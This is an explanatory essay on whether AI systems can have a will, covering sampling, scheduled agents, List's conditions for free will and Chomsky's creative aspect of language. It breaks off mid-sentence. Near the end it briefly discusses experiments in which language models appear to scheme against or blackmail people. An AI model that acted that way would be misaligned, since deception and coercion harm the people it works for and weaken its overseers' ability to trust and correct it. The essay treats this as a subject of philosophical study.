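# Whether AI Systems Can Have a Will, and Whether Human Self-Prompting and New Ideas Differ in Kind from What AI Does

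## What a will is, and how a language model is set going

A will is the capacity to decide on a goal or an action and to act on that decision. People who doubt that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have one often point out that a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produces nothing until someone types a question, and stops once its answer is complete. A person, by contrast, may start digging a pond on a Sunday afternoon without being asked.

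This contrast combines the question of who starts an activity with the question of who supplies the new idea. The pond was the digger's own idea, while doubters say a chatbot only rearranges what people have already written. But an employee whose boss orders them to invent a product may still think of something new, and someone who washes the dishes unasked invents nothing. Evidence about who starts an activity therefore doesn't settle who supplies the new idea, or vice versa.

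### Will, free will, spontaneity and consciousness

Free will is a will that also meets some condition of freedom, and accounts differ on what that condition is. One proposed condition is having real alternatives. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room and locked in with a friend he longs to see. The man wakes, is glad of the company and stays. He exercised a will, because he settled on staying and acted on that, but he could not have left.

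Spontaneity means starting a thought or action from within, not merely in response to something outside. A tune that comes into someone's head in a silent room is spontaneous, even though the person didn't decide to think of it. A waiter who brings water because a guest asked for it is exercising a will, but with little or no spontaneity.

To be conscious is to have experiences. Someone lying awake with toothache is conscious without deciding to do anything. It is harder to say whether a will can exist without consciousness, and the usual test case is a company. Fourie (2026) describes two opposing views in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn its staff's intentions into the corporation's own decision, so the firm is an agent and more than the sum of its members. Manuel Velasquez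 replied that actions always originate in the members, whose minds literally contain intentions, and that the firm has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If French is right, a firm that decides to close a factory has something like a will, though hardly anyone thinks the firm has experiences.

There are three main positions on free will. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, hold that people have free will and that it requires choices that earlier events do not determine. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every choice, for example when people act on their own reasons. Sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people truly deserve praise or blame. On this view, lacking free will would not set an AI system apart from people.

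Philosophers also disagree about what a will is. Christian List ascribes one to a system wherever doing so best explains what the system does, while Immanuel Kant and Harry Frankfurt, in different ways, require that an agent endorse its own ends. Applying any of these tests to a machine requires an accurate picture of how it works.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. Training it to predict what comes next in text sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. A program splits the input text, or prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses these tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

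Suppose the prompt is "She opened the" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow: "door" with probability 0.6, "window" with 0.3 and "letter" with 0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 gives "door", one from 0.6 to 0.9 gives "window", and anything higher gives "letter". If the number is 0.72, the program appends "window" to the text and feeds "She opened the window" back into the network. The network computes new probabilities for the next token, the program draws again, and the cycle repeats until the program draws an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit.

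Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results again add up to one:

p′(i) = p(i)^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

For the three tokens above, rounded to two places, that gives:

| Temperature | "door" | "window" | "letter" |
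|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A low temperature raises the probability of the most likely token, and a high one raises the probability of unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Programs can also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 would rule out "letter" here. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, and a threshold of 0.8 would also rule out "letter".

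*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that the random draw is not an act of choice, even though the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. On his account, randomness makes an outcome indeterminate without giving it an author, and an action is free when the agent acts for reasons and owns what it does. Keshet is surely right about the draw. Raising a machine's temperature from 0.5 to 2 does not give it more of a will. The random number also usually comes from a formula, so a program that starts from the same value and repeats the same arithmetic will produce the same text again. Keshet denies that free will depends on indeterminism, so his objection is not that earlier events determine the output. This position puts him close to the compatibilists.

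Keshet also concludes that such models lack the kind of agency that free will and moral responsibility require. The point about sampling is not enough to support this conclusion, which he bases on a distinction between intrinsic and derived "aboutness". When a person sees a dog in the yard and thinks that it is there, the thought is about the dog for that person. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. Keshet holds that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived aboutness. He says the same of reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps and sometimes several candidate answers before a final one, because the same token-by-token mechanism generates the steps.

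That last inference is less secure, because describing how a process runs at its smallest step does not by itself show what the whole process amounts to. People deliberate, for example, although no single nerve cell does. Keshet also describes training as predicting collected text, with no sampling. This is true of the first and largest stage, but developers commonly then train the model on its own sampled outputs and reward the ones that succeed, so human text is not the only thing that shapes the weights.

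Whatever sets a language model going lies in the software around it, and there is little room to dispute this. Between calls, the model is a set of numbers in storage, and nothing happens until a program feeds it an input.

### From a model to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with memory and tools, so that it takes many steps without a new human message. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model may respond with a request in a fixed format, such as a request to read today's calendar. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. This is literally self-prompting, because each output becomes part of the next prompt. People do something comparable in inner speech.

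The weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed. An agent that has handled someone's email for half a year has the same weights as on its first day, unless the supplier has swapped in another model. The text in its files is what changes. For example, in the template supplied with OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, the agent keeps daily notes. Every few days it is meant to read through them, copy what seems worth keeping into a long-term memory file, and delete what is out of date. The managed agents in Lens' *Workspace Files* load seven such files on every call, including one for personality and one for goals, both of which the agent can edit.

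The files alter the probabilities because they become part of the input. A stored note that the study has no window would lower the probability of "window" from 0.3 towards zero. An agent can therefore rewrite its own stated goals and behave differently afterwards, even though its weights have not changed.

The remaining part is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals without a new human message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, as of May 2026, described a timer that fired every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the program sent the model a short standing text in place of a user's message. The text told the agent to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The program discarded such replies, so the user saw nothing on quiet rounds. A user could restrict the heartbeat to certain hours or switch it off by setting the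 interval to zero. If the checklist existed but was blank, the program skipped the round to save the cost of a call. If there was no checklist, the program ran the round anyway and left the model to decide what to do.

By November 2026 the developers had moved the heartbeat into the program's general scheduler. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a job named "Proactive check", which also runs every half hour by default and which the owner can edit, disable or permanently delete. Other systems use similar timers. The one described in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* waits until the conversation is idle and then inserts its prompt "as a normal user turn".

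Consumer products followed a little later. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers schedule actions for set times, such as a summary of the financial news at market close. The user still had to specify each action. At a machine-learning conference that year, Lu, Yang and colleagues noted that most agent systems were still reactive and set out to build agents that would anticipate tasks and begin them without an explicit request.

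That description now fits products on general sale. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". A dot can run checks on a schedule, and ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can also respond to events in services such as Gmail or Slack. Dots also do what OpenAI calls proactive research, looking through the user's connected apps before the user has requested anything. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, this mode can only read and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser, and neither the user's rules nor the dot can lift those limits. Separate approval rules cover acting on the findings. In an example OpenAI gave at the launch, retold in Engadget's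 *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a tester's dot found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester had agreed. Since December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, users can see what a dot is monitoring in the background and delete tasks they no longer want.

Meta's agent, Muse, appeared three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises "unprompted" suggestions and work that continues after the user closes the app, with a check before sensitive actions such as a purchase. It does not explain what triggers an unprompted suggestion, but some event must, such as a clock or a new email, because the weights do not run by themselves. An agent can also start unasked without a good reason. The reviewer in Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* received a stream of notifications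 about emails that would otherwise have been left unread or deleted.

### Difference in kind, in degree, or by design

The strength of a claim that people can do something AI cannot depends on which of three types of difference it asserts. A difference in kind could not be removed by more training, larger scale or a change of set-up. For example, if purposes require a living body, a bigger model still won't have any. A difference of degree can shrink or grow, as with the length of the tasks an agent can finish. A reversible design choice is a difference that exists because developers built the system one way when they could have built it another.

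One can sort a claim by asking what would have to change for the difference to disappear. A single working counterexample refutes a claim that humans and AI differ in kind. Present failures cannot prove such a claim, however many there are, because the next system may succeed. Anyone defending the claim therefore needs an argument that no set-up could ever remove the difference.

As stated, the claim that "AI only answers when asked" describes a design choice. It is true of an ordinary chatbot, but the same model, with the same weights, can run both a chatbot and an agent that wakes every half hour. In OpenClaw's earlier version, a single number in a settings file controlled this difference. OpenAI's read-only limit on proactive research is another design choice, which governs what an agent may do once it has started.

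A defender can answer that the heartbeat is just a question in disguise. This is partly right, because OpenClaw and Nous Research both deliver the timer's text to the model as if a user had sent it, and somebody wrote that text. The agent therefore acts on input, even though no person is asking at that moment. But the defender has moved from a claim about whether anybody asked to the claim that whatever the agent does traces back to something outside it. That claim needs its own argument, because alarm clocks, hunger and remarks that a parent made thirty years ago also prompt people to act. An agent can also run without a timer. A program can feed each output back in as the next input, so that only the opening text comes from outside, and researchers have run agents in much this way with no task at all.

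The opening text can determine more or less of what an agent does. A checklist line about urgent unread email determines nearly everything that follows, while a general instruction to deal with whatever needs attention determines far less. The general instruction is about what a manager might tell a capable new employee on the first morning. But the employee took the job for reasons of their own, perhaps to pay the rent or to learn the trade, whereas the agent checks the inbox because somebody else wants it checked. Changing the timer that starts the agent would not affect that difference. Whether it is a difference in kind depends on what a will has to be.

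## The view that a will is a capacity to choose, known by what it explains

On a fairly modest view, a system has a will if it can choose between actions in pursuit of its goals, and we have evidence that it can when we can't explain its behaviour well without assuming so. It doesn't matter whether the system is made of cells or software, or whether someone else gave it its task. So an agent that checks an inbox for its owner could have a will, provided its goals really explain what it does.

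### From Dennett's stance to List's test

The method comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain a system by treating it as matter that obeys physical laws, which Dennett called the physical stance. We can also ascribe beliefs and goals to it and work out what something with them would do, which he called the intentional stance. List illustrates the difference in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* with two taxi rides. A passenger asks one driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to go to King's Cross, and arrives both times. A complete physical account would describe nerve signals and engine parts and might never show what the two journeys have in common. The short intentional account is that each driver understood the request and had a reason to carry it out.

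Dennett used the success of such explanations to define an intentional system as anything that people can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance. This seems to make agency depend on the observer, so List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of these explanations as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. For List, if we need to mention goals to explain a system, that is evidence that the system really has them, much as the need to mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

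On List's version, the evidence that a system is an agent can mislead. Suppose engineers found a short mechanical explanation for behavior that had seemed explicable only by the system's goals. They would lose their reason for thinking it an agent, and might conclude that it never was one. On Dennett's definition, it would remain an intentional system for as long as predictions based on its goals worked.

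List first circulated the paper in December 2024 and finalised it for the journal *Synthese* in August 2025, so its examples, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, mostly predate the personal agents now on sale.

### The three conditions

According to List, free will has three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action it could take. It must also have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Intentional agency and causal control together roughly describe a will, and alternative possibilities make it a free one. Locke's man in the locked room had a will even though he had no alternative to staying.

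List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Neither definition mentions brains. Critics object that a chatbot has no stable states of this kind, since it may give conflicting answers to the same question worded differently. List regards this as largely an empirical matter and cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They found individual units inside language models that reliably encoded places and dates, and the models' representations remained stable when the prompts changed. Such findings support the claim about beliefs but are little evidence of desires, because a system can represent how things are without representing a state to bring about.

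Some philosophers deny that alternatives are required. When the authorities told Martin Luther to renounce his criticism of the Church, he reportedly answered that he could do no other, and Dennett took this as a free act without an alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List also argues that intentional explanation presupposes alternatives. Someone who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that several parties were on the ballot, that the voter compared them, and that the comparison settled the choice. The question of why a self-driving car drove on rather than stopped has the same form.

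For causal control, List uses a test from the philosophy of causation. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two statements about what would have happened, known as counterfactuals, are both true:

1. If the agent did not have the mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the mental state in other, similar circumstances, it would still perform the action.

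A committee member who intends to vote yes raises an arm. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it if the room had been slightly warmer. If one nerve cell had fired a moment later, the member's exact brain state would have been different, but the member would still have intended to vote yes and raised the arm. List concludes that the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the precise brain state that realises it.

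The same test works on software. Suppose an AI agent has a stored goal of keeping a trip under €500 and declines a €620 flight. If the goal caused the agent to decline, deleting it should lead the agent to book, and small changes to the wording of the airline's offer should not. Engineers can make both changes and rerun the agent from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Causal control is therefore easier to check in an AI agent than in a person.

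### How a fixed mechanism can leave alternatives open

Alternative possibilities look harder for a machine to have, since a program restarted from exactly the same state repeats its output. People face a similar difficulty if physics is deterministic, so that the complete state of the world at one time permits only one future. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) presents a model of a system described at two levels in response to this difficulty.

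A very small system illustrates the idea. At the fine level, it starts in state a1 or a2, and a fixed rule turns a1 into b and a2 into c. Suppose an observer works at a coarser level and calls both a1 and a2 A, but can still tell b from c.

| Level of description | Possible histories | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | a1 → b, a2 → c | Only b from a1, and only c from a2 |
| Coarse | A → b, A → c | Either b or c from A |

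List calls a system deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some time also agree ever after. If h and h′ are possible histories, and hₜ and h′ₜ are the parts of them up to time t, the condition is:

if hₜ = h′ₜ, then h = h′

The fine histories satisfy this condition because they already differ at the start, but the coarse histories violate it because both begin with A and then diverge. The coarse state still depends entirely on the fine one, since A cannot change unless the fine state changes. But several fine states can realise the same coarse state, so a system can be deterministic at the fine level and not at the coarse level.

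List holds that the psychological level is what matters to choice. A person who wants chocolate and believes there is some in the kitchen could be in any of countless brain states. If some of those states lead to going to the kitchen and others to staying on the sofa, both actions are possible given the person's psychological state. The usual argument against free will is that only one future is physically possible, so only one action is possible for the agent. List denies that the second claim follows from the first.

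Opponents reply that this openness is only ignorance. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) gives the analogy of a video game in which two strings of code produce the same scene on the screen, but one always leads to one outcome and the other to a different one. The player thinks both outcomes are possible. But the game is running on only one of the strings, and a player who found out which would rightly conclude that there had never been an alternative. According to this objection, List can secure real alternatives only by letting the past or the laws of nature vary, as older compatibilists openly did. Gebharter (2019) makes a related objection in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*. He uses a probabilistic model, built on assumptions that List's approach is committed to, to argue that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent.

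List answers the charge of ignorance in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. Openness at the coarse level means only that the coarse state does not determine what follows, however much the fine state does. List adds that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from those the person notices, so their theories treat options as real rather than merely imagined. This shows that the coarse and fine descriptions are consistent, but it does not explain why the coarse one should decide whether a person is free, so the video-game objection still applies there.

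The dispute does little to separate people from machines, however. If physics is deterministic and the objection succeeds, neither people nor programs have alternatives. If physics is not deterministic, engineers can connect a program to a physical source of randomness, and its future will be open too.

### Why the explanation has to be clearly better

A different worry is that the argument proves too much, because almost any coarse description leaves something open. Someone who knows only that a coin is in the air must allow for both heads and tails, and someone who knows only that a music box is playing cannot tell which note comes next, but neither object is choosing anything. Similarly, a description of a chatbot that includes its prompt but not its random starting value allows for many answers. This openness comes from random sampling, which, as Keshet argued, is not choosing.

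List accepts that free will takes more than openness, and he distinguishes randomness from having options. On this account, a choice belongs to the agent if the agent intentionally favours the option, could have taken another, and acts because of that intention. But an observer needs a reason to say that the agent has options while the coin lands by chance. List's method provides only one, which is that the best explanation of the agent treats it as choosing and the best explanation of the coin doesn't. The toy system therefore removes an obstacle to free will, but the case that any particular system has free will must rest on the quality of the explanation.

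List would ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser is clearly superior to not doing so. A basic chess computer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. One can describe it as choosing the best move, or as applying a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. List holds that the second description works equally well, so there is no reason to ascribe free will to the computer. Similarly, one can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical account of the switch explains just as much.

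The conclusion about the thermostat is secure, but the one about the chess computer is less so. List concedes in a footnote that the redescription may not have eliminated choice if nobody can state the fixed rule without mentioning the score to be maximised. A person playing against the computer also can't work through its calculations, so the practical way to predict its next move is to take the intentional stance and ask which move would help it win.

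List suggests that a system may qualify once it is so complex that explaining it without goals becomes practically infeasible. But complexity can't be sufficient by itself. Nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule, yet meteorologists can predict it from pressure and temperature without ascribing goals to it. A description in terms of goals must therefore also work better than other high-level descriptions. For a language model, one obvious alternative is that it continues a text the way people usually continue texts of that kind. An observer who is quick to see minds may overlook such alternatives.

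The two descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions. Suppose the agent with the €500 limit finds that the airline has split the fare into a ticket and a compulsory baggage fee, each below the limit but together above it. An agent that represents the limit as a goal should add the two amounts and decline, while a system that only reproduces the usual course of a booking conversation might accept. One case would prove little, but if the agent kept to its limit across many unfamiliar tricks, its behavior would become hard to explain without goals.

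### Martela's two agents

The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela goes further than List by applying the conditions to particular systems. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he argues that language models with added memory and planning have what he calls functional free will. Something has functional free will if an outside observer can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela defended this approach by saying that nobody can observe anything "from the inside".

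One of his two cases is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. According to the summary of *Voyager*, the language model GPT-4 proposes the agent's next tasks and writes the skills for them as computer code. The agent stores these skills in a library and combines them into new ones, without a person directing its exploration. Its self-prompting therefore extends to choosing its tasks. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a review of such agents, describes a cycle of setting a goal, planning, acting, reflecting and revising, and compares it with the cycle psychologists find in human intention.

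The other case is an imaginary killer drone called "Spitenik", to which Martela gave the cognitive functions of present unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concluded that both agents seem to meet all three conditions and that the result applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

Voyager is better evidence than the drone. Its tasks and skills are stored as readable text and code, so a researcher could replace one task with another and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If it does, and if rewording a task makes no difference, both of List's counterfactuals hold. The drone can illustrate what the conditions mean, but it can't show that any machine meets them, because it is hypothetical and Martela stipulates what it does.

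List agrees with the general approach but differs from Martela on two points. He aims to set out a test, not to claim that current systems pass it. He also rejects Martela's contrast between functional and physical free will, because it might make functional free will sound like a lesser kind. List thinks there is only one kind of free will, and that it exists at the level of agents if it exists at all.

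The same paper allows that free will may come in degrees. One system may have a wider range of goals than another, more options to choose from, or firmer control over what it does. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise describes agency as a continuum and places current language models in the middle, between aimless tools and fully human-like agents. If this is right, the difference between Voyager and a person is one of degree, though it may be very large.

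### Prompts, predictability and consciousness

List considers the objection that AI acts only when asked, in a version by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Nyholm argued in 2018 that people should regard such machines as collaborating with humans, who initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do, rather than as acting on their own. List replies that a system has free will while it is making choices, even if it needs a prompt to start. A hibernating animal does nothing for months, but its agency is only dormant. List also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance, and says that one can think of it as taking initiatives.

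The comparison with hibernation addresses an agent's idle periods but is less helpful on supervision. An animal wakes through processes in its own body and then acts unsupervised, whereas a person may check every step an agent takes. But how closely people supervise an agent is largely a design choice. Nyholm's description fits a self-driving car with an attentive passenger much better than it fits an agent that works through the night and reports in the morning.

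Predictability is a weaker objection. List avoids alcohol and orders a soft drink at every restaurant, which any friend who knows List's reasons could predict. A choice is still a choice when the reasons for it are well known. The same is true of an agent that always declines flights above its limit. Unpredictability would not show that the agent chooses either, since a faulty program can be very hard to predict.

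List also answers the objection that it would be absurd for a phone to acquire free will when its owner installs an app. He says free will would belong to the whole agent that the hardware runs, not to the hardware, just as it belongs to a person and not to the brain as an organ. On this view, two language model agents with the same weights but different goals and memories in their files would be two candidates for a will.

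List does not think free will requires consciousness. Free will, as he defines it, concerns what an outside observer can describe, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be the subject. A being that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would therefore meet his three conditions, and having experiences would not be enough to meet them if a being could choose nothing. List grants that humans and other complex animals may well have both free will and consciousness, and that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness. Those philosophers would deny that an unfeeling machine can meet even the first condition.

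Free will in this sense is not enough to make a system morally responsible. List finds it plausible that great apes meet the three conditions, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought, which responsibility also requires. Martela, too, treats free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Aalto University nevertheless suggested that responsibility might move from the developer to the AI agent. Martela was more cautious in the interview with ZME Science. He said that if a dog attacks a child, people blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible, and that developers likewise carry the main responsibility for a drone.

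### Whether an agent must be able to revise its ultimate goals

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think that List's test stops too early. Their 2026 critique, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without a person intervening at each step |
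| Strong free will | Functional autonomy, plus the ability to revise ultimate goals in the light of values |
| Moral responsibility | Strong free will, plus sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons |

The critique places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy and argues that List's conditions describe only that. It holds that strong free will requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret, because caring about a value involves feeling something. It also warns that developers could escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision.

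Parts of this critique do not apply to List's view. List denies that free will is enough for responsibility, so the view would not support a developer who tried that excuse. List also explicitly calls free will an emergent phenomenon and makes causation by mental states one of its conditions, contrary to the critique's claim that List rejects emergence and treats agent-level descriptions as mere summaries with no causal force.

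The critique's appeal to experiments is stronger. In the studies it cites, people ascribed free will to robots only when they presumed the robots were conscious, and emotions such as guilt played a part in those judgements. List says that his three conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will, but these results suggest that people ordinarily require more than those conditions. Surveys of opinion cannot, however, settle what free will is.

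An agent whose job is to cut a company's energy bill might revise every step of its plan without ever evaluating whether the bill was worth cutting. A person can decide after twenty years that a career was a mistake. List's conditions could be true of both, even though only the person can reconsider an ultimate goal. The requirement about ultimate goals captures this difference.

Some agents can already edit the file that holds their goals, but that alone does not give them this power. If an agent changes the file to serve some other instruction, its ultimate goal has stayed the same. Human revisions can look similar. Someone who gives up a career for their children usually cared about the children already, so one long-standing value has outweighed another. If all human revision works like this, people differ from agents only in degree, in how many values they have and how freely they can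 weigh them against one another.

The critique requires more than this. Following the philosopher Robert Kane, it holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and that a goal written by a developer can never meet that standard, however cleverly the system pursues it. List thinks people can't control everything that shaped their character either. The demand for feeling is a separate requirement. If only a conscious being can care about a value, a longer memory or a new timer would not be enough to give an AI agent strong free will, and the question would become whether AI can be conscious. Companies are again a test case, since a company can drop a profitable product on principle. The critique's defenders could answer, following Velasquez, that only the company's members care about the principle.

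## The view that human speech is free of stimuli and machine output is not

List looks for a will in behaviour that goals explain well. Others, in a much older tradition, look for it in behaviour that nothing in the surroundings explains, and their main example is ordinary talk. They hold that people can say something new and fitting without anything making them say it, while a machine only reacts.

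### From Descartes to Chomsky

René Descartes proposed a test of this kind in 1637. He accepted the "mechanical philosophy" of the time, which explained everything in nature by the parts of things and the contact between them. He asked how anyone could tell a person from a machine that looked like one. In the passage that *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces, such a machine might ask what people want when they touch it in one place and cry out that it is hurt when they touch it in another. But Descartes thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. He therefore took varied and fitting speech as a sign of a mind, which he believed was an immaterial soul.

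Chatbots now pass this test as Descartes worded it, since they give varied and fitting answers to almost anything people type. Separating people from machines by their speech now requires a stricter test, such as the one Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, published in 1668. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) takes Cordemoy to require words that do not arise necessarily from the speaker's surroundings, that fit what the listener has been saying, and that give the listener a new but relevant idea. For example, while two friends are complaining about the rent, one might mention a cousin whose flat will be empty from June. Their surroundings did not make that remark inevitable, but it fits the conversation and tells the other friend something new and relevant.

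Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar of language, went further. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, a 2026 manuscript with no named author, quotes him describing human mental power as a "sudden and unforeseen intrusion" into a path otherwise governed by cause and effect.

In the twentieth century the linguist Noam Chomsky revived these observations under the name "the creative aspect of language use". It has three marks, and Carchidi stresses that speech must have all of them at once:

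| Mark | Meaning | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | There is no limit to the number of different sentences a speaker can produce | A lift that announces one of twelve floors |
| Stimulus-free | No identifiable feature of the speaker's surroundings or state fixes what the speaker says | A cry of pain |
| Appropriate | The words fit the situation, and other people can follow them | A program that strings random words together |

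"Creative" has a technical meaning here that covers ordinary remarks, such as the one about the cousin's flat. Chomsky also connected the idea with the will. In his summary of Descartes, a machine can be "impelled" to act but not "inclined", while people are often inclined to act without being impelled. For example, a dinner guest may feel inclined to mention the burnt potatoes and still keep quiet.

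Chomsky did not take over the immaterial soul. He divided the problem in two, with the help of work by Alan Turing and others on what machines can compute, which showed how a finite set of rules can give unlimited results. Two rules are enough to illustrate this:

1. "The cat slept" is a sentence.
2. Putting "Mary said that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence.

Grammatical rules can produce "Mary said that the cat slept", then "Mary said that Mary said that the cat slept", and so on without end. A very short program can apply these rules, but they don't specify when to say any of the sentences. Generative linguistics, the school that Chomsky founded, studies the rules that make unlimited speech possible and sets aside how people choose what to say. According to Carchidi, linguists deliberately lowered their ambitions because this choice seems to be neither determined nor random,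 and science has no good way of explaining something that is neither. Chomsky suspects that the choice will remain a mystery but has not ruled out an explanation.

### The stimulus that appears only afterwards

Much of the case for stimulus-freedom goes back to Chomsky's 1959 article *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. Skinner, known for his studies of animal behaviour, set out in his book to identify the variables that control what people say and how they combine to determine each utterance. He wanted to describe them in terms such as stimulus and reinforcement, which already had a fairly clear meaning in animal experiments. A rat, for instance, may learn to press a lever when a light comes on. The experimenter can describe the light beforehand and predict that the rat will press.

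Chomsky argued that speech does not work like this. Someone who sees a red chair may say "red" or "chair", and a follower of Skinner would name the colour as the stimulus in the first case and the object in the second. But the same person might have said that the chair looked uncomfortable, or asked whether the shop delivers. Some property of the scene will match each remark, though as Chomsky wrote, "we do not know what the current stimuli are until he responds". A stimulus identified only afterwards cannot be used to predict what someone will say. It is also no longer a feature of the outside world, because it depends on what the speaker happened to notice.

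This is a strong objection to Skinner's kind of explanation, but it does not show that speech has no causes, since processes in the brain may determine what a speaker notices and says. The 2026 manuscript replies that appealing to complicated inner processes is incomplete, because it does not explain how people keep finding, among infinitely many possible sentences, the few that others will recognise as fitting. That complaint was fair until someone built a mechanism that could do this.

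### Productivity without creativity

The manuscript applies Chomsky's distinction between productivity and creativity to AI. Productivity is the ability to combine given elements into new structures according to rules. Creativity is the use of that ability in ways that are appropriate but not determined by any identifiable stimulus. According to the manuscript, language models have great and growing productivity but no creativity.

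The main reason for this view is that a model's output is always a function of its input. The model does nothing until it receives an input, and then it always produces an output. An observer can know this without knowing the prompt's subject or the user's mood, and so does not face Skinner's difficulty in identifying a stimulus beforehand.

Models' answers nevertheless suit the situation, and increasingly often. In 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 far from usable in practice, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The manuscript calls this fit between answer and situation "functional appropriateness". Developers have shaped the outputs to serve people's purposes, so a model can only function or malfunction.

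It takes the same view of experiments in which models appear to scheme or to blackmail someone. It argues that researchers who call such models misaligned are describing a malfunction, and that the experiments are possible only because the model cannot choose otherwise. This last inference is weak, because psychologists also find that certain situations reliably produce certain behaviour in people, and they don't conclude that their subjects had no choice.

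On this account, even a new mathematical proof shows only productivity. The manuscript's example is an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced the disproof in response to its input, as it does any other output. It probably ran several times, and people judged one of the results to be correct. According to the manuscript, it would make no difference if the model understood that the disproof was right.

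The verdict therefore does not depend on how original the mathematics is. A doctoral student who solved a problem set by a supervisor might write exactly the same pages, but the manuscript's verdict on the student would be different, because people can turn their abilities to any purpose at any time. The argument is about what governs the use of an ability, so it cannot show that AI is unable to supply a new idea. Creativity in the everyday sense is the subject of a separate dispute. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) reconsiders whether it requires an agent with intentions.

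The contrast between functional and human appropriateness also needs more support. Other people shape what children say too, by correcting them, laughing, or looking puzzled. Joel Leibo and colleagues' theory (indexed in *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*) treats much of human social behaviour as pattern completion based on what a culture has taught people to expect. If they are right, people and language models learn what is appropriate in broadly similar ways.

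### Missing causes and unknown causes

The manuscript applies different tests to models and people. It treats a model's output as tied to stimuli because an input leads to some output or other, but it treats human speech as free of stimuli because it finds nothing in the surroundings that determines a person's particular words.

People and models differ less when they are asked the same question. People also usually give some answer to a direct question. If a user sends a model a photograph of the red chair and asks for an interesting remark, nobody can tell from the prompt whether the model will discuss the joints, the price or the designer. After reading the answer, an observer can point to the part of the photograph that prompted it, which is the procedure Chomsky criticised in Skinner.

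People can also ignore a question, whereas a model must compute something whenever a program calls it. But the user sees no reply if the model immediately outputs an end-of-text marker, or outputs the code word that makes OpenClaw display nothing.

The phrase "a function of the input" also leaves out most of what determines an output. Written in full, the relation is:

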